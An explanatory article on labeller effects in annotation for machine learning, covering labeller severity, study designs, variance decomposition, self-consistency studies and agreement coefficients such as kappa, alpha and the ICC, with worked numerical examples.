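# Labeller effects in crowd-sourced and expert annotation

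## What labellers do and what a labeller effect is

A labeller effect is any part of a label that depends on who gave it and not only on the thing labelled. Suppose two people read the same 100 online comments and mark each one as harmful or not. One marks 20 as harmful and the other marks 40. The comments can't explain the difference, since both people read the same ones, and it is too large to come from a few slips of attention. The person who marked 40 is more severe, which means they have a stable tendency to call comments harmful more often than other people do. If that person labelled 5,000 comments for a training set, the tendency would affect the whole set, and a model trained on it would learn a lower threshold for harm than one trained on the other person's labels. Severity is the simplest labeller effect, but labellers also differ in how consistently they apply their own standard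 and in how they interpret particular comments.

### What labels are for, and who gives them

Developers use labels to train classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. For example, people mark thousands of comments as harmful or not, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match their marks as closely as possible. Developers also use labels to train reward models. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and developers use those scores to improve a chatbot. Developers also use labels to test models, either as an answer key or as direct ratings of what a model wrote. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) note in *Position* that human labels are used at all these stages, and that preference labels are closer to opinions than to facts.

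The effect of a labeller's severity depends on how the labels are used. When they train a classifier, severity shifts its threshold. When labellers choose between two answers, severity mostly cancels out because a harsh labeller marks both answers down alike, but personal preferences still matter, such as a liking for long answers or for whichever answer comes first. When labels are used to test models, severity directly affects the scores, so two equally good models can score differently if different people rated them.

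*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) lists four kinds of labeller: crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks through companies such as Prolific or Scale AI), domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, researchers and graduate students, and language models. Crowd workers are fast and cheap but vary in quality and training, while experts are expensive and scarce.

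Language models can now match people on some labelling work. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked people, and then six language models, to read research papers in natural language processing and record, under 26 headings, how each paper had collected its human labels. Two people agreed on 79.2% of entries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585 (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with individual people on 74.8% of entries, with an alpha of 0.602. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, at least on a task that consists largely of finding stated facts. However, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter list biases that language models share with human respondents, including a preference for the first option and a tendency to agree.

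### Three to five labels and a majority vote

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of collecting labels from three to five people for each item and merging them into one before releasing the data. The labels are usually merged by majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its labellers chose. Majority voting is easy to carry out and often does well compared with more elaborate methods. But it assumes that all labellers are equally reliable and skilled and that their errors fall uniformly at random, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) explains. The two people with the 100 comments do not fit this assumption.

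In practice, items often have fewer than three labellers. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. Forty-eight used a simple majority rule. Thirteen had a single labeller per item at some stage. Most of the datasets that sent each item to only part of the labelling pool used two labellers per item.

How much later readers can learn about labeller effects depends on the form in which a dataset's labels are released. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four forms. The most common contains only the merged label, so a comment that split its labellers three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed. Some datasets give the split, which shows which comments were contentious but not whether the same two people dissented every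 time. To study labeller effects, researchers need a release that shows this by attaching an anonymous identifier to each label. A few datasets add facts about the labellers, such as age or gender.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured how well the merged label represents the individual labellers. In a set of 58,011 texts labelled for emotion by 82 people, 27 of the 82 agreed only weakly with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust (a Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, below 0.3). In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 labellers, more than 450 showed similarly low agreement. These figures need careful interpretation because kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, and a person can disagree with the majority out of carelessness as well as conviction. Investigating the reason for a disagreement would require the individual labels, which dataset releases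 usually omit.

Papers often leave out other details of the labelling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the language model to examine 2,667 labelling tasks. The papers reported where the labellers came from for 90.4% of the tasks, but whether they had been trained for only 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that built datasets.

### Crossed, nested and sparse designs

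Whether a dataset can reveal labeller effects at all depends on who labelled what. In a crossed design every labeller labels every item. With three labellers and six items, a cross marking each label given:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Ben | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Cem | × | × | × | × | × | × |

In a crossed design, every labeller labels every item, so any difference between their totals comes from the labellers and not from the items. This makes labellers simple to compare, but each added labeller raises the cost. DICES 350, in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, is one of the few large examples. Small crossed designs are common. In 47 of the hate-speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, every labeller labelled every item, but none of the 47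 had more than seven labellers.

In a nested design each labeller has items that nobody else sees:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | × | × | | | | |
| Ben | | | × | × | | |
| Cem | | | | | × | × |

In a nested design, each item goes to only one labeller. This covers many items at the lowest cost, but it is the least informative design for studying labellers. If Ana flags twice as many comments as Ben, she may be stricter or her comments may be nastier, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. Random assignment helps because, over many items, each person's share should be about equally nasty. Even then, we can't separate a labeller's odd reading of one comment from the content of that comment.

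A sparse design lies in between. Each labeller sees only some items, but the sets overlap:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | × | × | × | × | | |
| Ben | | | × | × | × | × |
| Cem | × | × | | | × | × |

Ana and Ben can be compared on items 3 and 4, Ben and Cem on 5 and 6, and Ana and Cem on 1 and 2. Larger pools rely on chains of such comparisons, so two people who never label the same item can still be compared indirectly through other labellers.

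Most large crowd-labelled datasets are sparse, though the number of items each person labels varies widely. According to *QuMAB* (2025), a paper on modelling individual labellers, 2,571 people labelled the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10H, at about 200 images each, while people labelling a collection of medical images did about 8 each. Some datasets are sparse overall but crossed within small batches. In a Stanford collection of 107,620 social media comments, for example, each batch of 20 comments had one group of labellers, who all labelled every comment in it. If no labeller works on more than one batch, the data can't distinguish a severe group of labellers from a batch of unusually nasty comments.

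### Why a thousand labels are not a thousand observations

Ten people who label 100 comments each produce as many labels as 1,000 people who label one comment each, but their labels give a less precise estimate of what share of comments people would call harmful. Statisticians call several measurements from one source repeated measures, and such measurements resemble each other. Once a labeller's first 50 labels have shown that she is severe, her next 50 add little information about how severe labellers are in general. The uncertainty that comes from differences in labellers' severity shrinks only as the number of people grows, so another 1,000 labels from the same ten people would not reduce it.

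Standard formulas for margins of error and significance tests assume independent observations, so an analyst who applies them to the ten people's labels will report too small a margin of error. Pandita and colleagues criticise earlier work on comparing models for treating the labels on each item as independent of those on every other item, even though most labellers rate many items.

### Fixed effects, random effects and the logit scale

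An analyst can account for labellers by adding a term for each of them to a statistical model, as either a fixed effect or a random effect. A fixed effect is a separate number for each labeller, which the analyst estimates from that person's labels alone. It suits a small panel whose members are themselves of interest, such as four radiologists at one hospital. A random effect treats the labellers as draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies, usually as a standard deviation. This suits a crowd, where the analyst is interested in what would happen with a different set of workers, not in any particular worker. It also avoids estimating thousands of separate numbers from a handful of labels each, but it requires the extra assumption that labellers' severity is unrelated to which items they receive.

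When the label is a yes or no, these terms usually apply on the logit scale. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and the scale runs without limit in both directions. The reason for using it is that probabilities run out of room. A labeller cannot be 20 percentage points more likely than others to flag a comment that others flag 95% of the time. On the logit scale the terms simply add up:

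logit(probability that labeller *i* marks item *j* as harmful) = harmfulness of *j* + severity of *i*

In the opening example, one person marked 20% of the comments, a logit of −1.39, and the other marked 40%, a logit of −0.41. The difference in severity is 0.98, which multiplies the odds of marking a comment by about 2.7. (A model that also allows for differences between comments would give a somewhat larger figure.) This difference changes the chance of marking most for borderline comments. If the lenient person would mark a comment half the time, the severe person would mark it 73% of the time. For a comment that the lenient person would mark 95% of the time, the severe person's figure is 98%, and for one at 1% it is just under 3%.

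A majority vote does not fix this, because voting averages out independent mistakes but strengthens a leaning that the voters share. If three people as lenient as the first labeller vote on the borderline comment, they label it harmful half the time. Three people as severe as the second label it harmful 82% of the time, which is further from 50% than any one of them would be alone.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a model of this kind to real labels. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, then reviewed the pooled judgements two months later. The outcome was whether a judgement departed from the consensus. On the logit scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 across items, 0.30 across labellers and 0.22 across rounds. A typical labeller departed from the consensus on a typical item about 18% of the time,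 and a labeller one standard deviation more error-prone did so about 23% of the time. The departure rate varied more across items than across labellers, though four labellers are very few from which to estimate a spread.

### Interviewers, examiners and diagnoses

These methods began outside machine learning. Researchers in educational and psychological testing introduced the idea that an observed score is a true value plus error, and with it the concept of reliability. Medical statisticians and econometricians developed models for misclassification, where the recorded category differs from the true one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a model that gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label to items with each true label.

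The closest precedent for labeller effects comes from surveys. Interviewers vary in how they ask questions, and answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble each other. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, trace the statistical treatment of this to Leslie Kish's 1962 work and report that the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer typically has a median below 0.02. Even a correlation of 0.02 almost doubles the variance of a survey average when each interviewer conducts 50 interviews. This increase in variance is known as the design effect.

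Eckman and colleagues made the general case in 2024 that collecting labels is much like running a survey and inherits its problems. Their comparison mostly casts the labeller as a respondent, someone who reads a question, forms a judgement and may take shortcuts. The 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues adds the other half and sets "interviewer effects" directly beside "annotator effects" as sources of measurement error. Spelled out, the correspondence looks like this:

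| Survey | Labelling |
|---|---|
| Interviewer | Labeller |
| Respondent | Item |
| Recorded answer | Label |
| Interviews per interviewer | Labels per labeller |
| Likeness of answers taken by one interviewer | Likeness of labels given by one labeller |

An interviewer only influences an answer that somebody else gives, whereas a labeller produces the whole label, so the small correlations found for interviewers are probably a poor guide to the size of labeller effects. Labelling also has the advantage that several people can label the same comment, whereas most surveys are nested because a respondent normally meets only one interviewer. That advantage is lost if nobody records who gave which label. Olson and colleagues ask survey organisations to publish at least an anonymous identifier for each interviewer, and Prabhakaran and colleagues ask dataset creators to release each labeller's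 own labels, preferably in anonymous form.

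## Bias, inconsistency and difference of view in a single labeller

Suppose a labeller gives a comment a harm rating of 6 when the right rating is 4. The labeller may rate everything high. They may find this particular comment worse than other people do, and would give it a 6 again next month. They may have misread a word, and would give it a 4 tomorrow. Or the instructions may have led everyone to rate such comments two points too high. An analyst can subtract a constant from the ratings of someone who rates everything high, and slips tend to average out over many labels, but neither subtracting a constant nor averaging corrects a mistake that everyone makes.

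### Four parts of a label

The rating that labeller *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* can be written as a sum:

label(*i*, *j*, *t*) = true value(*j*) + shared error(*j*) + shift(*i*) + difference(*i*, *j*) + occasion(*i*, *j*, *t*)

A labeller's severity is a stable shift that applies equally to all items. The labeller-by-item difference is a shift that applies only to particular items. For example, someone of average severity might always rate jokes about religion two points higher than everyone else does and jokes about politics two points lower. Occasion variation is the difference between the ratings the same person gives the same item at different times. Shared error is the gap between the true value and the average rating that the whole pool of labellers would give.

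Occasion variation can occur even when a labeller is careful. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models people who find more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one, and it separates this forced choice from error. Such a person could choose differently on another occasion without having made a mistake either time.

Whether a bias counts as shift or shared error depends on who is in the pool. If nine in ten labellers are lenient, their leniency is mostly shared error, and the tenth looks severe even if they are right.

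### A worked example

Three labellers rate four comments from 1 (harmless) to 7 (extremely harmful), so here a severe labeller is one who gives high ratings.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A is the most severe and B the most lenient. If severity were the only difference between them, each rating would equal the item's mean plus the labeller's mean minus the overall mean. For B on item 1 that gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. B actually gave 1, which leaves −1 unexplained. The same subtraction for every rating gives:

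| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The squares of these leftovers add up to 8. The leftovers in each row and column must sum to zero, so only (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 of the twelve are free to vary. Dividing 8 by 6 gives a remainder variance of 1.33.

The labeller means are 5, 3 and 4, and their variance is 1. Part of that variance is due to chance, because each mean averages four ratings and a quarter of the remainder variance, or 0.33, is therefore included. Subtracting this leaves a labeller variance of 0.67. The item means are 3, 3, 5 and 5, and their variance is 1.33. Each averages three ratings, so subtracting a third of the remainder variance, or 0.44, leaves an item variance of 0.89.

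The three components add up to 2.89. Items account for 31% of this total, labellers for 23% and the remainder for 46%. The items' share is the reliability of a single rating. Twelve ratings are far too few to estimate these shares properly, but the arithmetic is the same for larger tables.

The remainder combines labeller-by-item differences with occasion variation, and this table can't separate them because each cell holds only one rating. Any division of the 1.33 between the two fits the ratings equally well. B's unexplained −1 on item 1, for example, may be a settled opinion about that comment or a slip.

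A second pass over the same items would separate occasion variation from labeller-by-item difference. If six of the twelve ratings changed by one point and the other six stayed the same, the average squared change would be 0.5. Both passes contribute occasion variation to each change, so its variance would be half of that, 0.25. This would leave about 1.08 of the original 1.33 as labeller-by-item difference. Labellers who remember their first answers will make occasion variation look smaller than it is. A mood that lasts a whole session can also look like a stable shift. If B felt unusually forgiving throughout the only session, for example, all four of B's ratings would drop.

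### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a similar division in their 2021 book *Noise*, which deals with judges, doctors, insurers and other professionals. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give its two equations:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error. Level noise is the consistent difference between one judge and another, and pattern noise is the variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Wahid and colleagues treat occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as fatigue or time pressure, as a part of pattern noise. The terms correspond as follows:

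| Part of a label | Term in *Noise* | Variance in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Bias | Cannot be estimated |
| Stable shift | Level noise | 0.67 |
| Labeller-by-item difference | Stable pattern noise | 1.33, together with occasion variation |
| Occasion variation | Occasion noise | 1.33, together with labeller-by-item difference |

System noise in the example is therefore the square root of 0.67 + 1.33, or about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale. If all the ratings were also one point too high, the mean squared error would be 1 + 2 = 3.

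Studies that use these terms do not always calculate them this way. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) define level noise as the standard deviation of the labellers' raw means, which partly reflects chance when people label few items. They first consider defining pattern noise as the standard deviation of the item means, but show that this gives 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. They instead take the standard deviation of the labels on each item and measure how much those standard deviations vary. This measure is zero under perfect agreement, but also when labellers disagree to the same degree on every item. Pattern noise figures from different audits are therefore not always comparable.

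### Errors that all labellers share

If every rating in the worked example were one point higher, all twelve would still fit on the scale and the overall mean would rise from 4 to 5, but the three variances would not change because they depend only on differences between ratings. Agreement between labellers therefore gives no information about shared error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe a team of shooters whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. Labellers' ratings usually have no known correct value to serve as the bull's-eye, so ratings with a shared error would look as good as accurate ones.

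Shared error can make data look better than they are. If all three labellers miss the sarcasm in item 2, their mistake lowers the item's mean, and the analysis counts the lower mean as a real difference between comments.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied the screen layout to measure how large such an effect can be. They randomly assigned each of 917 crowd workers to one of five layouts and had them label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Every tweet received three labels in each layout.

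| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

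All layouts used the same tweets, and with about 180 people randomly assigned to each, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of almost seven percentage points in hate speech labels. A team using only the one-screen layout would have found 26.8% and had no reason to suspect that another layout would give 33.5%. Collecting more labels with that layout would have confirmed the lower figure.

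The layout also affected classifiers trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues tested these classifiers on labels from all five layouts combined. For offensive language, the classifier trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets) of 0.772, against 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. Kern and colleagues point out that the differences between layouts are noise if each tweet has one true label, but that the layouts may also have produced equally valid answers. Randomising the layout shows that labels depend on it, but only an outside standard could show which layout's labels are closer to the truth.

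### Disagreeing with the group and disagreeing with oneself

Chew and colleagues built a statistical model from similar parts and fitted it to real labels. They start with a label that equals the item's true value plus an error, *Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ, and divide the error into three:

*ε*ᵢⱼₜ = *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of item *j*, which can mislead everyone, *ρ*ᵢ is a stable tendency of labeller *i*, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ comes from passing circumstances. For categories, they add the terms on an underlying scale and convert the total into the probability of a correct label:

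*Y*\*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ and P(correct) = Φ(*Y*\*ᵢⱼₜ)

Because the outcome is whether the label is correct, *ρ*ᵢ measures how error-prone a labeller is but not the direction of their errors. A very lenient labeller and a very severe one can therefore have the same *ρ*ᵢ.

To allow for legitimate differences of interpretation, Chew and colleagues then give each labeller a personal truth for each item, *μ*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ. The term *δ*ᵢⱼ is a labeller-by-item difference, now counted as part of what the labeller believes and not as error. The general model makes the label depend on all the terms:

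*Y*ᵢⱼₜ ~ *f*(*μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, *β*ⱼ, *ρ*ᵢ, *σ*ᵢⱼₜ)

The data come from the 500 sentence pairs described earlier. The four labellers also wrote an explanation for each label. In the second round, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written it. This allows two definitions of error.

Under the consensus definition, a label is wrong if it differs from the one whose explanations won the most approval in the second round. Under the self-review definition, it is wrong if the labeller later rejected their own explanation. The two regressions, with **X**ⱼ standing for features of the item such as sentence length, are:

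consensus: logit P(error) = **X**ⱼ**β** + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

self-review: logit P(error) = **X**ⱼ**β** + *ρ*ᵢ

When the models used a random effect for each item instead of item features, the standard deviation across labellers was 0.30 under the consensus definition and 1.19 under the self-review definition. The standard deviation across items was 0.74 under consensus and 0.05 under self-review. Under the self-review definition, a typical labeller rejected about 7% of their own explanations. Labellers one standard deviation below and above that would reject about 2% and 21%.

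Items were ambiguous if someone had approved more than one label for them. Compared with other items, the odds that a labeller disagreed with the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, but the odds that labellers rejected their own answer on review were only 0.68 times as high. People therefore tended to stand by their answers on the items they disagreed about. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in these data reflects stable differences between people more than the difficulty of the items.

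Their third model makes this conclusion less secure. It predicts whether judge *k* accepts the label that labeller *i* gave to item *j*:

logit P(accept) = *α* + *u*(labeller *i*) + *u*(judge *k*) + *u*(item *j*) + *u*(pair *i*, *k*)

The pair term is there to capture labellers and judges who understand each other unusually well or badly. Chew and colleagues propose that if a task has one truth, item variance should dominate, and if people have their own truths, the labeller and pair variances should be far larger than the item variance. The standard deviations from 7,710 judgements were:

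| Source | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 |
| Item | 0.97 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.48 |
| Labeller | 0.13 |

This fits neither profile. Acceptance depended heavily on who judged an explanation and hardly at all on who wrote it. A typical judge accepted about 90%, while judges one standard deviation stricter or more lenient would accept about 76% or 97%. The large figure under self-review therefore probably arose because some of the four judged everyone's work strictly, including their own. Such strictness does not show that they read the sentences differently in the first place. The pair term is better evidence for different readings, but 4 of the 16 pairs consist of a person judging their own work, so some of it may reflect leniency towards oneself.

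The study also reveals little about occasion variation, because nobody labelled the sentence pairs twice. The model's two "trials", whose standard deviation was 0.22, are two ways of scoring the same label. One compares it with the consensus, and the other also considers whether the labeller later accepted the explanation.

A more basic limit is that a standard deviation across four people is very uncertain. Even if we knew each person's tendency exactly and those tendencies were normally distributed, a figure of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.17 to 1.1, and a figure of 1.19 with an overlapping range of about 0.67 to 4.4. The estimates describe these four people, and we can infer little from them about labellers in general. Chew and colleagues also warn that the components can be hard to separate when there are few labellers and few repeated labels.

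### How often labellers contradict themselves

Measuring occasion variation requires asking the same person the same question twice, and researchers in natural language processing rarely report doing this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported how well labellers agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation.

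They then ran their own test. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks and did so again two weeks later.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
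| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed their answer about a quarter of the time. All of them did this, not only a few careless workers, since even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of their labels. The least consistent repeated 67.5%.

Comparing the two columns also gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between labellers. If there were no such differences, two people would disagree as often as one person disagrees with themselves. Overall, two people disagreed 33.3% of the time and one person with themselves 25.8% of the time, so more than three quarters of the disagreement between people would have occurred without lasting differences. The share was about two thirds for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These figures probably overstate inconsistency on ordinary data because Abercrombie and colleagues chose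 items on which earlier labellers had disagreed. Of the 30 people who started, 14 dropped out or left some of the work unfinished.

Inconsistency matters more if the inconsistent labellers also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found this pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the labellers gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

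Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Four of the seven pairs of requests differed in harmfulness, so a careful labeller should rate those differently. In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

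The scale may also partly explain the link between consistency and severity. Someone who rates nearly every request at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whereas someone who uses the middle of the scale can move in either direction. Filtering by consistency could then select severe labellers, whether or not they are more accurate. The 18.6% shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which labellers the analyst keeps, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

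### The rater-state hypothesis

Occasion variation averages out over many labellers if it is unrelated from one labeller to another, but not if the same working conditions push many of them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this may happen to people who compare chatbot answers under stress or after long exposure to distressing material, and that these people may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation.

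Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence for this hypothesis. The reports of psychological strain they cite come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how far those reports apply to people who rank answers.

They calculate that if a fraction *f* of the labels come from people in the altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring one answer by *δ*, the overall probability changes by *fδ*. With hypothetical values of *f* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift. It is small for one pair of answers, but training could amplify it if it recurred across a whole class of prompts.

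If the hypothesis is right, a labeller's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, and the resulting models should be most validating on prompts about distress or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. Preferences that stay stable over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, would be evidence against it. A company with the right records could check these predictions, but outsiders could not test the effect of exposure because they do not have each labeller's history.

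*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports experimental evidence that people became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. This finding is not evidence that distress caused the change.

### A labeller who is consistent but always differs

A labeller might mark a comment as harmful whenever it mocks a religion, while her colleagues do so only if it also threatens or insults someone. If she gives the same comments exactly the same labels two months later, carelessness or a passing mood can't explain why she differs from her colleagues, but it is not obvious whether her labels are wrong.

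The argument that the labels are wrong is that the labeller is measuring something other than what the developer wants to measure. Her consistency doesn't make the labels right, just as a badly printed ruler is still wrong if it gives the same reading every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one labeller who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every test of consistency, but averaging their ratings would mix two different qualities. Such differences also raise a question of fairness if the labels decide what happens to people. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes that two judges who follow different fixed rules create noise without any randomness. A defendant's sentence then depends on which judge hears the case, even if both judges are principled.

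Her labels are arguably legitimate because nobody told her what counts as harm. If the instructions only ask whether a comment is harmful, she has answered the question, and her colleagues' narrower reading is no better justified than hers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) limits the term "label noise" to a mismatch between the label someone reports and what they think. By that definition, her labels contain no noise. Her colleagues may also agree with each other because they share a background, a risk that van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) raise in *Whose truth is it anyway?* If so, a different pool of labellers might have sided with her.

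Either argument can be correct, depending on whether the task sets a criterion. Van der Velden and colleagues show how much this matters. They asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States what position a political party was taking in a sentence. Some sentences were explicit, such as one in which Democrats call for a tax on carbon emissions. Others were vague, such as one saying that carbon emissions policy "should be implemented differently". Nearly everyone read the explicit sentences correctly, but most people also found a position in the vague ones. Those answers were wrong under a strict definition, which requires the sentence itself to give a direction, but many were right under a lenient one, which allows readers to use what they know about the party.

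In the case of the religious jokes, a second round of labels has already ruled out slips. The developer can also check whether the labeller differs from her colleagues on comments where the instructions leave no room for interpretation. If she does, she has probably misunderstood the task. If she differs only on vague cases, as people did in the political experiment, inability is a poor explanation. Her written reasons would show whether she is applying a different definition or has missed something in the text. It would also help to know whether other people share her pattern, but that alone would not settle the matter. Chew and colleagues point out that people may agree because they share a view, a misleading shortcut or the same training.

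Agreement statistics have not so far been enough to separate error from opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to disagree with each other but keep to their own answers on subjective items, and to disagree with each other and also change their own answers on ambiguous ones. In a small test, they asked two researchers to classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks), and their final classifications had no significant relation to labellers' agreement with each other or with themselves.

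A more direct test is to give the labeller a precise definition of harm and ask her to label the comments again. If she changes her answers, her earlier labels came from unclear instructions, which the developer can fix. If she understands the definition and keeps her answers, she disagrees with the definition. A company enforcing a published policy should then count her labels as errors, but a company trying to learn what the public considers harmful should keep them.

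## Reliability of one label, of an average and of experts

Two people who label comments at random can still agree most of the time. If each marks 5% of comments as harmful without reading them, they will agree on about 90%, almost always because both left the comment unmarked. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of how informative the labels are about the items. Analysts use coefficients that correct for chance agreement, or estimate reliability, which is the share of variance in the labels that is due to differences between items.

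### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two labellers with what they would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of giving each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the person who marked 40 of the 100 comments as harmful included all 20 that the other person marked, the two agree on 80 comments. By chance, both would mark a comment 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so they would agree 56% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55. The two never put a pair of comments in opposite orders, so kappa is below 1 only because they differ in severity.

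Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and pools everyone's labels to calculate chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

The two people disagree on 20% of the comments. Of their combined 200 labels, 60 are "harmful", so two labels drawn at random would differ 42.2% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422 = 0.53. Alpha works with any number of labellers, even if some of them skipped items. For numerical ratings it uses squared differences, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

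Both coefficients also depend on how much the items vary. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) had four people rate how far language models had recognised a user's delusions, over 449 model-days (one model on one day). Alpha was 0.84 for one model but slightly negative for four others, even though the raters agreed more about those four models than about any other. Those models never left the lowest stage, so there was almost no variation between days, and a few stray ratings were enough to bring alpha below zero.

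### Reliability when level matters and when only ranking matters

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses reliability as a ratio of variances. The worked example with three labellers and four comments gave an item variance of 0.89, a labeller variance of 0.67 and a remainder of 1.33. If the absolute level of a rating matters, severity counts as error, and one label has the reliability of 0.31 found earlier. Averaging three labellers divides both error variances by three:

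0.89 / (0.89 + 0.67/3 + 1.33/3) = 0.57

If only the ranking of the comments matters, the labeller variance drops out:

0.89 / (0.89 + 1.33) = 0.40 for one label

0.89 / (0.89 + 1.33/3) = 0.67 for the mean of three

Severity does not affect the ranking because it moves all of a labeller's ratings by the same amount. If labeller A became a point harsher, every comment's average would rise by a third of a point and their order would stay the same. This holds only when the same labellers rate every comment. If each comment went to a different three labellers, a comment could rank high just because its labellers were harsh, and 0.57 would be the right figure for ranking too.

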